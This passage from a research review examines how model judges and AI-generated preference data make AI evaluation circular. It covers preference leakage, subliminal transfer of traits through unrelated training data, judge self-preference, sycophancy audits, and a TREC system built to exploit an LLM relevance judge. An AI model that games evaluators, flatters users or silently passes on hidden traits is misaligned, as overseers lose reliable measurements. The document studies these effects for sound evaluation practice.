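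The method uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers write one sample statement for each point on the scale, and the software measures how similar the answer is to each statement. For an answer beginning "Maybe. It depends", the similarities to the five statements were 0.838, 0.829, 0.895, 0.816 and 0.812. The software rescales these to run from 0 to 1 and converts them into weights, which gives the third statement about 94% of the total. The weighted average rating is 2.9, which rounds to 3.

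On 69 answers written by a person, the embedding method matched the expected rating in 65% to 77% of cases, depending on the embedding model and settings. Claude Haiku 4.5 matched it in 87% and GPT-4o in up to 83%. Claude then wrote 345 new answers, each meant to express a particular rating, and three methods scored them:

| Scoring method | Exact match | Average error | Variance of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
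| Claude, which wrote the answers | 73% | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 75% | −0.15 | 0.23 |
| Embedding model | 50% | +0.08 | 0.87 |

Claude did not do clearly better than GPT-4o on these answers, as it should have if a model favoured its own writing. The small difference in average error may reflect a same-model effect, but most of the pattern is common to both models. Switching to another company's model would therefore do little to make the scoring independent.

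Vera Pichardo interprets the low variance of the language models' errors as artificial precision, but greater accuracy would also reduce the variance. To show that the precision is artificial, researchers would need several people to score the same answers and find that they disagree more than the models do. The study has only one human rater, who considered about a fifth of the 69 expected ratings open to dispute. The 345 generated answers are scored against the ratings that Claude was told to express, so a scorer can do well by associating the same wording with each rating as Claude does.

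Separating the steps also doesn't solve the larger problem, which is that a model still wrote the answers. A flawless scoring method would rate those answers accurately, but people might have answered differently. A comparison with real respondents checks both steps together. Vera Pichardo cites one by Maier and colleagues, who used a version of the embedding method on 57 product surveys with 9,300 human responses and reached 90% of human retest reliability.

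### Whether simulation narrows or widens research

Psychologists have long drawn general conclusions about people from participants in rich Western countries. In *AI Surrogates and Illusions of Generalizability in Cognitive Science*, Crockett and Messeri argue that simulated participants could make this problem worse, even though a prompt can describe people from anywhere. A study with simulated participants from fifty countries looks broader than one with students from a single university, so researchers may believe its findings generalise further than they do.

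Hullman and colleagues report that models can be less accurate, and their answers less varied, for older people, historically disadvantaged groups and others who are poorly represented on the internet. They also describe a study in which models answered questions about what it is like to have a certain identity, and the answers resembled what outsiders expect of a group more than what its members say about themselves. A researcher who simulates a minority because its members are hard to recruit may therefore be measuring other people's impressions of them.

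*AI Tools Can Enhance, Not Threaten, Generalizability*, a published reply, accepts the criticism of replacing participants with models but calls it incomplete. It argues that models can also make research with more diverse people feasible, provided that researchers combine them with human validation. Samples are narrow, according to the reply, because cross-cultural studies are expensive, conventional recruitment fails in some marginalised communities, and historical populations are out of reach.

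The two sides therefore agree about much of what this section describes, and the reply's condition helps distinguish between its own examples. A model that translates a questionnaire or finds confusing wording can make a study in ten countries affordable, and people in those countries still give the answers. Nobody can collect new answers from a historical population. Researchers can compare a simulated population with surviving letters, diaries and records, but the model may have learned from those documents.

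## Preference data generated by models

Unlike a simulated customer or survey respondent, a model that supplies preference data changes the system being tested, because developers train the assistant to give the kinds of answers the model picked. A good score from a related judge may then show only that the training worked.

### How the same model can enter twice

Suppose a developer has one model, Model A, choose between answers. Model A or a close relative can also enter at every other step.

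| Step | What happens | How Model A can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The developer collects questions and requests | Model A writes some of them |
| Candidate answers | Several models answer each prompt | Model A is one of them |
| Choice | Model A picks the better answer | It compares its own answers with others |
| Training | The developer trains a reward model on the choices, or trains the assistant on them directly | The assistant is a smaller model from the same family |
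| Test | A model judge compares the assistant with a competitor | The judge is Model A or a relative |

If Model A tends to pick answers that end with a summary, an assistant trained on its choices will learn to add summaries. If Model A is also the judge, those summaries will raise the assistant's score, even if people find them tiresome.

### The first datasets of AI feedback

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced human labels for harmlessness with a model's choices. The model compared two answers to a harmful request and chose the one that better fitted a principle from a short written list. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and on human choices about helpfulness, then used it to train an assistant. Crowdworkers preferred this assistant to those trained on human harmlessness labels.

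That check was independent of the model's choices, but the comparison somewhat favored the new assistant. The crowdworkers who provided the earlier labels had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. For the final comparison, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, which was also the kind of answer they wanted the new assistant to give.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) simulated crowdworkers in both training and testing, at about a fiftieth of the cost. They wanted a cheap way to develop training methods before using them with human data. Their 13 simulated annotators, built from several OpenAI models and prompts, matched the majority of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. For training, the researchers also flipped 25% of the choices at random to imitate human inconsistency. When they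 repeated the training with human preferences and had people judge the results, the methods ranked almost exactly as they had in the simulation (a rank correlation of 0.98).

Another of their results shows how circular evidence can mislead. They measured how often each model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model. When simulated annotators judged the answers, reinforcement learning on simulated preferences raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. When people judged them, the starting model won 44% of comparisons and the best model trained this way won 43%. Yet the simulated annotators agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another.

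Training on a model's preferences can still work. The human win rate rose to 50% when the researchers used a single, consistent GPT-4 annotator without the random flips, and to 55% when they trained on real human preferences. GPT-4's choices were therefore useful training data, but the researchers needed human judges to establish that. They would have been wrong to cite the simulated annotators' judgments as proof that people would prefer the first model.

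Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, produced AI feedback on a much larger scale. They had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each of 63,967 prompts, and GPT-4 scored the answers on four qualities, including truthfulness and helpfulness. GPT-4 was also in the pool, so if every model was equally likely to be drawn, it scored one of its own answers on about 24% (4/17) of the prompts.

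The researchers trained a reward model on these scores and tested it on four datasets of human choices. It predicted 66.8% of the choices on average, compared with 50% for guessing, so GPT-4's scores contained information about human preferences. Adding human-labelled data to the training set raised the average to 71.0%, but those data came from the same sources as three of the four test datasets. On the fourth, accuracy barely changed (65.1% and 65.2%).

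### Preference data in 2025 and 2026

In the Olmo 3 recipe described earlier, developers collect a fixed set of pairs before training. Others have a model judge score answers while training is under way. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the assistant writes several answers to the same prompt and the judge scores each one. The software converts each score into an advantage:

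advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If the judge scores four answers 6, 7, 7 and 8, only the answer that scored 8 becomes more likely. Even a slight but consistent preference in the judge can affect training, because the calculation compares each answer only with the others in its group.

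The judge may have learned from another model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes how to train a small judge on a stronger model's verdicts, and warns that the small judge inherits biases such as a preference for long answers. The stronger model can therefore influence a test that doesn't name it. The choice of judge also affects what the assistant learns. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judges and found a length bias in all of them except Skywork.

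Some researchers train models on model-made labels and then ask people to judge the results. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to label preference pairs. In a direct test with a small human sample, people compared the trained models' answers without knowing which model wrote them. With one training method, the model trained on the probe's labels won 76.2% of comparisons against a model trained on 50,000 original labels. With DPO, it lost to the one trained on the original labels but beat one trained on random labels. A model judge favoured the same side as people in all six comparisons.

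### Preference leakage

A model acting as a judge may favour another model that learned from the judge's own answers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Preference Leakage*. They gave 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B, then finetuned separate copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B on each model's answers. They started from pretrained versions without instruction tuning, to keep out the influence of other models' answers. The three large models then judged the finetuned models against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

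Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives the student of model i. The preference leakage score for two models is

PLS(i, j) = ½ × {[WR(i, i) − AVG(i, j)] / AVG(i, j) + [WR(j, j) − AVG(j, i)] / AVG(j, i)}

AVG(i, j) = ½ × [WR(i, i) + WR(i, j)]

Suppose Model A gives its own student a win rate of 60% against Model B's student, while Model B gives A's student 45%. A's student averages 52.5%, and Model A's figure is 14.3% above that average. B's student gets 40% from Model A and 55% from Model B, which averages 47.5%, and Model B's figure is 15.8% above that average. The score is the mean of these two percentages, 15.0%. When the students are about equally good, the score roughly equals the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, here 60 − 45 = 15 percentage points.

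This score uses no human labels, so it shows that judges' verdicts differ depending on how they are related to the student models, but not which judge is right. If people gave A's student a win rate of 60%, Model A would be right and the whole gap would be due to Model B. If people gave it 45%, the reverse would be true. The score would be 15.0% in both cases.

These are the averages over the two tests, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers added later:

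| Pair of models | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Gemini-1.5 and Claude-3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude-3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| LLaMA-3.3 and Claude-3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

Every pair that includes Gemini scores above 10%, while the pair of GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 scores close to zero. A score near zero could mean that neither judge favours its own student, or that the judges have similar preferences and each also rewards what the other's student learned.

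The model that writes the training data does not have to be the judge itself. Li and colleagues tested three kinds of relatedness with the GPT-4o and Gemini pair and Mistral students:

- **Same model.** The judge wrote the training data, which gave the 23.6% in the table.
- **Inheritance.** A Mistral model learned from the judge's answers and then wrote the training data for a second Mistral model. The score was 19.3% when it answered the same prompts again and 22.3% with new prompts.
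- **Same family.** The judges were other models from the same developers. The score was 8.9% with GPT-4-turbo and Gemini-1.5-pro, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro.

In the inheritance case, the student was never trained on the judge's own answers. Developers who train on a small open model's output could create the same link without knowing which larger model the small one had learned from.

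Much of the effect seems to come from style. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

Training on preference labels alone produced much less leakage. The leakage score was 23.6% in the main experiment, where student models learned to imitate whole answers, but 5.2% when the large models only chose between two answers and the students were trained on those choices with DPO.

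### Checks with human labels and newer models

Li and colleagues also compared the judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators, who chose between the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to that verdict, Gemini favoured its own students most, GPT-4o less and LLaMA-3.3 least. This fits the scores above, although a win rate from 100 questions is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

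A second analysis compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is the judge, with LMArena, where people vote. Three Vicuna models, trained on GPT models' output, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval. This is weak evidence, because a difference of about one place among 41 models could have many causes.

A third used pairs of answers that people had already labelled, and measured how much more often the judge wrongly favoured GPT-4's side than the other. The difference was 17.8 percentage points, and telling the judge to be impartial did not reduce it. Adjusting for the bias measured on similar held-out pairs reduced it to 7.3 points. According to the paper's appendix, however, each pair contained one answer by GPT-4 and one by its student, so the measure may reflect GPT-4's preference for its own answers more than leakage to its students.

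The researchers found similar scores with Qwen-3 students and in Chinese, but the judges in all these experiments are now old. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) also reports that LLaVA-1.5, a model that reads images, tends to favour two successors whose training used its data or data from its family. One successor also reuses a component of LLaVA-1.5, so training data may not be the only cause. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a study that adjusted for answer quality and still found that judges favoured their own family.

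Some researchers now choose judges to avoid such links. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) excludes the teacher's and student's model families from its panel of judges. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) uses different judges for training and evaluation, but acknowledges that the judges' pretraining data may still overlap.

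Model judges from different companies can still share errors. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 checked whether sources support the claims attributed to them. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.83 with each other and about 0.47 with people.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers can look for a teacher model's style in its answers, but some traits pass through data that show no sign of them. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes their experiment. Cloud's team told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and finetuned another copy of the same model on the rest. That copy then named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the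 baseline.

This can happen because the teacher and the student start with the same parameters. The instruction to love owls slightly changes the probabilities of everything the teacher writes, including numbers. As the student learns to reproduce those numbers, its parameters change in a way similar to how they would if it were trained to favour owls. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that most of the effect comes from the few positions in the text where teachers with different traits would have written different tokens.

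Gisler and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the text could block the transfer. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. A model judge discarded unfaithful paraphrases, and a filter removed words connected with dolphins. A student trained on the remainder chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than one trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The effect was almost as large (18.1 points) when the sentences insulted dolphins. It was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 for wolves and elephants, and not statistically significant for owls. The researchers inspected paraphrases flagged by a second model judge but did not have people check the paraphrases systematically, so small differences in meaning may have remained.

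A judge model's choices can also pass a trait to a student model trained on them. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a neutral student model wrote number sequences, and a judge model instructed to love a particular animal ranked them. The researchers trained one copy of the student on the judge's choices and another on the same choices reversed. The first copy showed the stronger preference for the animal on 96% of questions for lions and 82% for cats, but only 52% for pandas.

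The researchers calculated how much the instruction raised the probability the judge assigned to each sequence, which isolates the trait. When the instructed judge instead chose the sequence it preferred, the expected effect did not appear.

Kim and Choi also found the effect in reinforcement learning, using a judge's probabilities as scores. The trait passed to the student in 17 of 48 settings, but the shifts were small and rarely changed which animal the student named. They detected no transfer with judges from another model family. Traits such as rudeness also passed to the student in some settings.

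In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) question how general subliminal learning is. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a finetuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. The effect also usually depended on using the same system prompt in training and testing. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with matching prompts and 12.9% without the prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

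Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that preferences transferred from teacher to student when they trained all the parameters of a small model, Pythia-160M. They also found much weaker transfer between models with different starting parameters, pretraining data and architectures. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of training runs produced a stronger preference than any control run, with a median increase of 35.3 percentage points among those runs. Between Pythia and OLMo models, the figures were 14% and 2.5 points. Choosing an unrelated teacher therefore reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

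Student models can pick up more than harmless animal preferences. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) reports that they also picked up their teachers' value preferences from the teachers' answers to ordinary test questions. Filters for objectionable content would miss this because the answers contain nothing objectionable. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes that several existing countermeasures require knowing which trait to look for. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. If the teacher also judges the student, it may not treat a shared trait as a fault.

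### Where benchmark labels come from

Reward-model benchmarks test whether a reward model or judge picks the better answer, so their labels need to come from a source independent of the models under test. The four datasets that Cui and colleagues used had human labels. Newer benchmarks can be less independent. Kohli notes that models generated some of the reference answers in the second version of RewardBench.

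A dataset can also mix labels from models and people. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a code-quality benchmark with human scores for 15 of its 54 directories. The researchers tuned a model until its scores were within 0.3 of the human ones on average, then used it to score the other 39. The paper discloses this and explains that the alternative was no benchmark. A judge can do well on those 39 directories by resembling the tuned model, so its results on the 15 with human scores are better evidence of how well it agrees with people.

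A correct label can also be useless for testing a judge. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) discusses labels based on how someone produced an item rather than on a blind reading of it, and calls them the common case. For example, a benchmark might always label a large model's answer as better than a small model's. Even if every label is right, a judge could score 100% by recognising the large model's style. Half of the Olmo 3 training pairs are labelled this way. They may work well for training, but a test built the same way could not show that a judge recognises quality.

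Human review does not fully restore independence. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people labelled quotations either on their own or after seeing a model's suggestions. Models appeared significantly more accurate when scored against the reviewed suggestions than against the labels people made on their own. A benchmark described as human-labelled should therefore state whether annotators saw a model's answer first.

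## Model judges in alignment evaluations

For many alignment questions, researchers cannot fix the labels before they test a model, as they do in a benchmark. An assistant can flatter or mislead a user in too many ways to list in advance, so someone has to read each answer to find out whether it did. Because large evaluations produce thousands of answers, researchers often use a model judge instead of human readers.

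### How a judge produces a score

The researcher gives the judge a prompt containing the user's question, the tested model's answer and a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes each grade. A rubric for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, might give 1 to answers that correct the user's mistake and 5 to answers that enthusiastically endorse it. The judge returns a grade, often with a written reason. In a pairwise test, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same question. A model's score is the share of comparisons it wins.

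The order in which a judge sees two answers can strongly affect which one it prefers. In *Who Judges Matters*, judges from four open model families compared each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time, and picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs. Random choices would differ in half the pairs, so these judges were partly choosing by position. The usual remedy is to run both orders and count a contradiction as a tie, which cancels the effect of position but also discards any real preference the judge had on those pairs. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of judges for an AI dental coach, avoids the problem by scoring each answer in its own prompt.

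### Checking a judge against people

To validate a model judge, researchers have people grade a sample of the same answers and calculate how often they agree with the judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a 2023 finding by Zheng and colleagues that strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat.

A raw agreement percentage is hard to interpret when most answers deserve the same grade. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge agreed with the researchers on whether a description was faithful in 102 of 105 responses. But the judge had called all 105 faithful, so it missed all three inaccurate ones. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance, as the error-consistency formula does. A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

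Chance agreement depends on how often each rater uses each label. A judge that always answers "faithful" would agree with the researchers on 102 responses whatever it read, so its κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0. The correction is often large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that raw agreement exceeded κ by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge it tested, including frontier models released up to April 2026.

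*LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examined language models used to spot faulty pairs in BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs in which one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. The models agreed with the majority of human judges on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But a panel of models flagged only 1.7% of the pairs when 5.5% were faulty, so it found less than a third of the faulty ones. No model was more useful for this task than a single human judge.

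If an assistant deceives its users in 2% of conversations, a model judge that never reports deception will still agree with careful human readers 98% of the time. Researchers who validate a judge of rare misbehaviour therefore need a sample with enough examples of it to measure how many the judge catches.

Human checks on model judges are often limited. *MetaSteer* (2026) compared its judge with one postgraduate student on 50 outputs and found moderately strong agreement (an intraclass correlation of about 0.70). Because there was only one annotator, the comparison cannot show whether the judge disagrees with people more than people disagree with one another.

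*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) uses model judges that make several small decisions, which software combines into a final label. The researchers had raters check the final labels because decisions that are mostly right can still produce a wrong label. Four of the six raters were people, including the first author, and the other two were Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The study rightly reports agreement separately for the human and model raters, since agreement with two more models doesn't show that people would agree with the labels.

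### How agreement varies by task

In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with over 70,000 items that people had already judged. They measured agreement with the human judgments using κ for categories and rank correlation (ρ) for graded scores. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, which had the highest average correlation on graded scores. The last column gives the agreement between one person and the combined human verdict, where several people had judged each item.

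| What the judge assessed | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions (LLMBar, natural set) | κ | 0.84 | – |
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | κ | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Recipes | ρ | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Conversation quality (Topical Chat) | ρ | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety in medical conversations (Medical-safety) | κ | 0.01 | – |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | κ | −0.24 | 0.27 |

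The last two rows are the most worrying for alignment research. Bavaresco and colleagues attribute the poor results on safety partly to the models' safety training, which led many of them to refuse or to give explanations instead of grades. They replaced invalid answers with random ones, which would pull κ towards zero but not below it, so refusals cannot account for the negative score on DICES-990. People also barely agreed with one another on that dataset.

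On graded tasks, all the models agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues tentatively suggest that models and non-experts both rely on surface features. The models also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-generated text, which is what model judges are usually used to grade. The two kinds of text came from different datasets, so a difference in difficulty may explain part of that result.

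Agreement between newer judges and humans still varies widely. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judges matched the combined labels of five experts on 135 examples with a κ of 0.77 to 0.84, about as well as the experts matched one another. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), the correlation between a judge and three human raters was 0.58 for image generation but 0.17 for outreach messages and 0.16 for invented acronyms. The difference fits Mukherjee and colleagues' finding that models do better on criteria with a verifiable answer. A laboratory that validates its judge on factual questions therefore learns little about how the judge will grade tact or flattery.

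### Self-preference

A model judge that scores its own answers above other models' may be biased, or its answers may be better. Early studies often could not tell which. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) gives Panickssery and colleagues (2024) as an example. They compared the scores that models gave their own texts with the scores they gave other models' texts, and linked the gap to the models' ability to recognise their own writing. A strong model would show such a gap even if it judged fairly.

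One way to separate a judge's bias toward its own answers from their real quality is to subtract an independent estimate of quality from its scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with "gold judgments" of the same answers. But the gold judgments come from a vote among three other models, so the comparison would count a mistake they share with the judge as real quality.

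Spiliopoulou and colleagues used people instead. Nine models answered 596 prompts, three trained raters scored every answer, and the nine models then scored the answers too. In simplified form, the researchers fitted this equation for each judge:

judge's score = a + b × human score + g (if the judge wrote the answer) + f (if a relative wrote it)

Here g measures self-preference and f measures preference for the judge's family. If b is 0.8, g is 0.25 and a is 0, a judge gives an answer that people score at 0.5 a score of 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did.

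GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified. Claude v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet hardly did, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers more harshly than others'. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while the Llama and Mistral judges did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 where most average scores fell between 0.90 and 1, but the scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet differed by no more than that. Because the human scores were noisy, adjusting for them may remove only part of a real difference in quality and count the rest as bias. The estimates stayed similar when the researchers replaced the human scores with those of judges from other families.

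*Who Judges Matters* compares how judges from different model families rate the same answers. Qwen and Yi each favoured their own family by 7.6 percentage points. Qwen gave its own family's answers 62.0% of the votes in their comparisons, while judges from the other families gave them 54.4%. Yi gave its own family's answers 49.7%, which looks fair until it is compared with the 42.1% they got from the other judges. The average over all four families was 6.7 points, which is more than most of the gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard. Adjusting for human verdicts barely changed the estimated effect. Familiar wording seems to play a part, since judges assigned tokens in their own family's text about twice the probability of tokens in other text, and the effect shrank by 61% once the researchers accounted for this.

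In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the self-preference in earlier studies was poor judging. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was the worse of two and replaced it with an equally unsuccessful answer from another model. A judge that votes for the replacement just as often is failing to tell which answer is better, rather than favouring itself. When they repeated four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues, poor judging accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, and about half of the results lost statistical significance after correcting for it.

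On AlpacaEval questions, Llama 3.1 8B assigned a 39.1% probability to its own inferior answers, but only 6.8 points more than to other models' inferior answers. In the Qwen 2.5 family, this gap grew with model size, from 4.9 points at 7 billion parameters to 9.2 at 14 billion and 11.9 at 32 billion. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) also initially found an apparent self-preference among ten judges, but it disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad.

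A judge's errors can make a test circular even if the judge does not favour related models. A judge that cannot answer a question will often accept wrong answers to it, and related models tend to fail on the same questions. Related models therefore gain an advantage, even though the judge would be just as likely to accept the same mistakes from an unrelated model.

### A judge that becomes part of the system

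All these studies test judges on models that were not built to get high scores from them. Researchers in document search have examined what happens when developers make the judge part of the system being evaluated.

In 2024, 75 search systems took part in a track of TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. For 27 of the queries, both people and UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model to grade relevance, judged which passages were relevant. The two sets of judgments produced very similar rankings of the systems. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.89. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that UMBRELA's judgments could replace fully manual ones.

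In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) argued against replacing human relevance judgments with a model's. Kendall's τ measures how closely the ranking of systems based on model judgments matches the one based on human judgments. Including bad systems raises τ, because they are easy to tell from good ones. Among the 20 best systems it was 0.51, so the two rankings ordered about a quarter of the pairs differently. Some of this may be noise, given only 27 queries, but researchers who claim an advance need to know which of the best systems is better.

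Clarke's team had also entered a system built to exploit automatic grading. It collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary rankings, had GPT-4o judge them, and ordered them by its ratings. The system placed 5th under UMBRELA and 28th under human assessment. The team did not need access to UMBRELA, because a similar model with a published prompt was close enough.

Using a judge inside a system can also bring real improvement. Another of the team's entries took the organisers' baseline and reordered its results by a model's grades, which raised it from 9th to 4th place in the human ranking. Clarke and Dietz then simulated a future in which everybody does this, by reordering every system's results with UMBRELA's grades. According to the human judgments, the systems consistently improved. But UMBRELA could no longer tell them apart properly:

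| Systems compared | τ with people, original systems | τ with people, after reordering |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five, τ fell to −0.40, meaning that the rankings disagreed about seven of the ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few to show much, but the scores were clearly inflated. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a 0-to-1 scale with UMBRELA's grades, but between 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades. The simulation is an extreme case because every system used the same grades that later determined its score. It is a realistic version of the BM25 example, in which a search method's own results define relevance.

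Dietz, in *LLM-Judge-as-a-System*, argues that the field will drift in this direction without anybody cheating. Researchers validate a judge on existing systems. Developers notice that its signal improves their products and build it in. The next systems differ from those on which the judge proved itself, so the earlier validation no longer covers them, and an inferior system can come out on top. Dietz gives four conditions for trusting a judge's scores:

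- The judge is independent of the system it scores, with no shared model family, prompts or training signals.
- It answers narrow questions that people can inspect instead of giving one overall verdict.
- The evaluation uses material from people that a model could not have guessed, such as a list of facts that a good answer must contain.
- People check the judge again in every round, on new systems.

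Evaluation designers can meet all of these except the first, which depends on how other people build their systems. Dietz also expects judges to become unable to distinguish between the best systems. A judge can compare systems only on qualities it recognises as relevant, so once the best systems have all of those qualities, it will score them alike even if people would not.

Adding more judges, hiding the labels or varying the prompt would not help for long, because developers can build each of these measures into a system too. Dietz says that human judgment cannot be built into a system this way. Developers train systems on human judgments, as in RLHF, but only on judgments people have already made. An evaluation is therefore protected by collecting new human judgments after the systems are finished.

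Alignment evaluations can drift in the same way, because developers train assistants on a judge's preferences and, as preference leakage shows, some of those preferences carry over to the assistants.

### Evaluations with partial human checks

Some alignment studies use a model judge and also have people grade part of the material, which can change the conclusion. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested whether models behave as they describe themselves in a questionnaire. Model judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's self-description, but human ratings of the same samples did not. If the researchers had used only model judges, the results would have appeared to support the questionnaire as a measure of behaviour. Averaging several judges would not have exposed the problem, because the judges shared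 the bias.

In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) audited sycophancy in eight Gemini models. The 350 prompts, most written by Claude 4.5 Opus, pressed the models to accept false claims, approve of bad conduct or praise the user. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview graded the 8,830 responses from 1 to 5, with higher grades for more sycophancy. It was also one of the eight models and got the best score.

A panel of five people checked 73 responses, chosen mainly because the judge's repeated votes had differed. The panel consisted of Keough, three family members and one other person, so Keough treats the result as a consistency check, not independent ground truth. The judge and the panel agreed on whether a response was sycophantic in 70 of the 73 cases (κ = 0.78). However, the panel found only nine sycophantic responses, and the judge missed three of them, so the confidence interval for κ is wide, from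 0.42 to 1.

The audit's main results are averages of the 1-to-5 grades, and the judge's grades had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the panel's. The high κ is therefore little evidence that the main results match human judgment. The low correlation may not be due to a flaw in the judge, because the panel members also agreed poorly with one another about severity (average κ of 0.21).

The large differences in the audit are still reasonably credible. Without special instructions, the average grade was 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 models and 2.64 for Gemini 2.5. A change in the judge's strictness is unlikely to explain the rise. DeepSeek V3 also graded a subset of the responses, and in the batch that covered all three generations, it was about half a point more lenient than the Gemini judge on each one. Telling the models to put truth before agreement cut the overall average from 2.21 to 1.16.

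Keough's claim that sycophancy did not improve between Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview is much weaker. The averages were 1.43 and 1.42, but Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview was the judge, so the second average comes from grading its own answers. A bias of a tenth of a point in either direction would change the conclusion, and Keough acknowledges that the data cannot show whether such a bias exists. Having the judge vote three times on each response does not solve this problem. In a later comparison of four judges, roughly half of the noise in the grades came from differences between judges, which repeated votes by one judge cannot measure.

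In the code-quality benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, people scored 15 of the 54 directories and a tuned model labelled the other 39. The researchers adjusted a judge on 15 directories until it exactly matched 80% of the human scores. The same judge matched 51.9% of the labels across all 54 directories. If the judge was adjusted on the same 15 directories that people scored for the benchmark, it matched 12 of the human scores and only 16 of the model's 39 labels, or 41%.

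The paper attributes the drop to overfitting, meaning that the researchers fitted the judge too closely to a small sample. The same drop could occur if people would have given different labels. Engineers would have to score some of the other 39 directories to distinguish between the two explanations.

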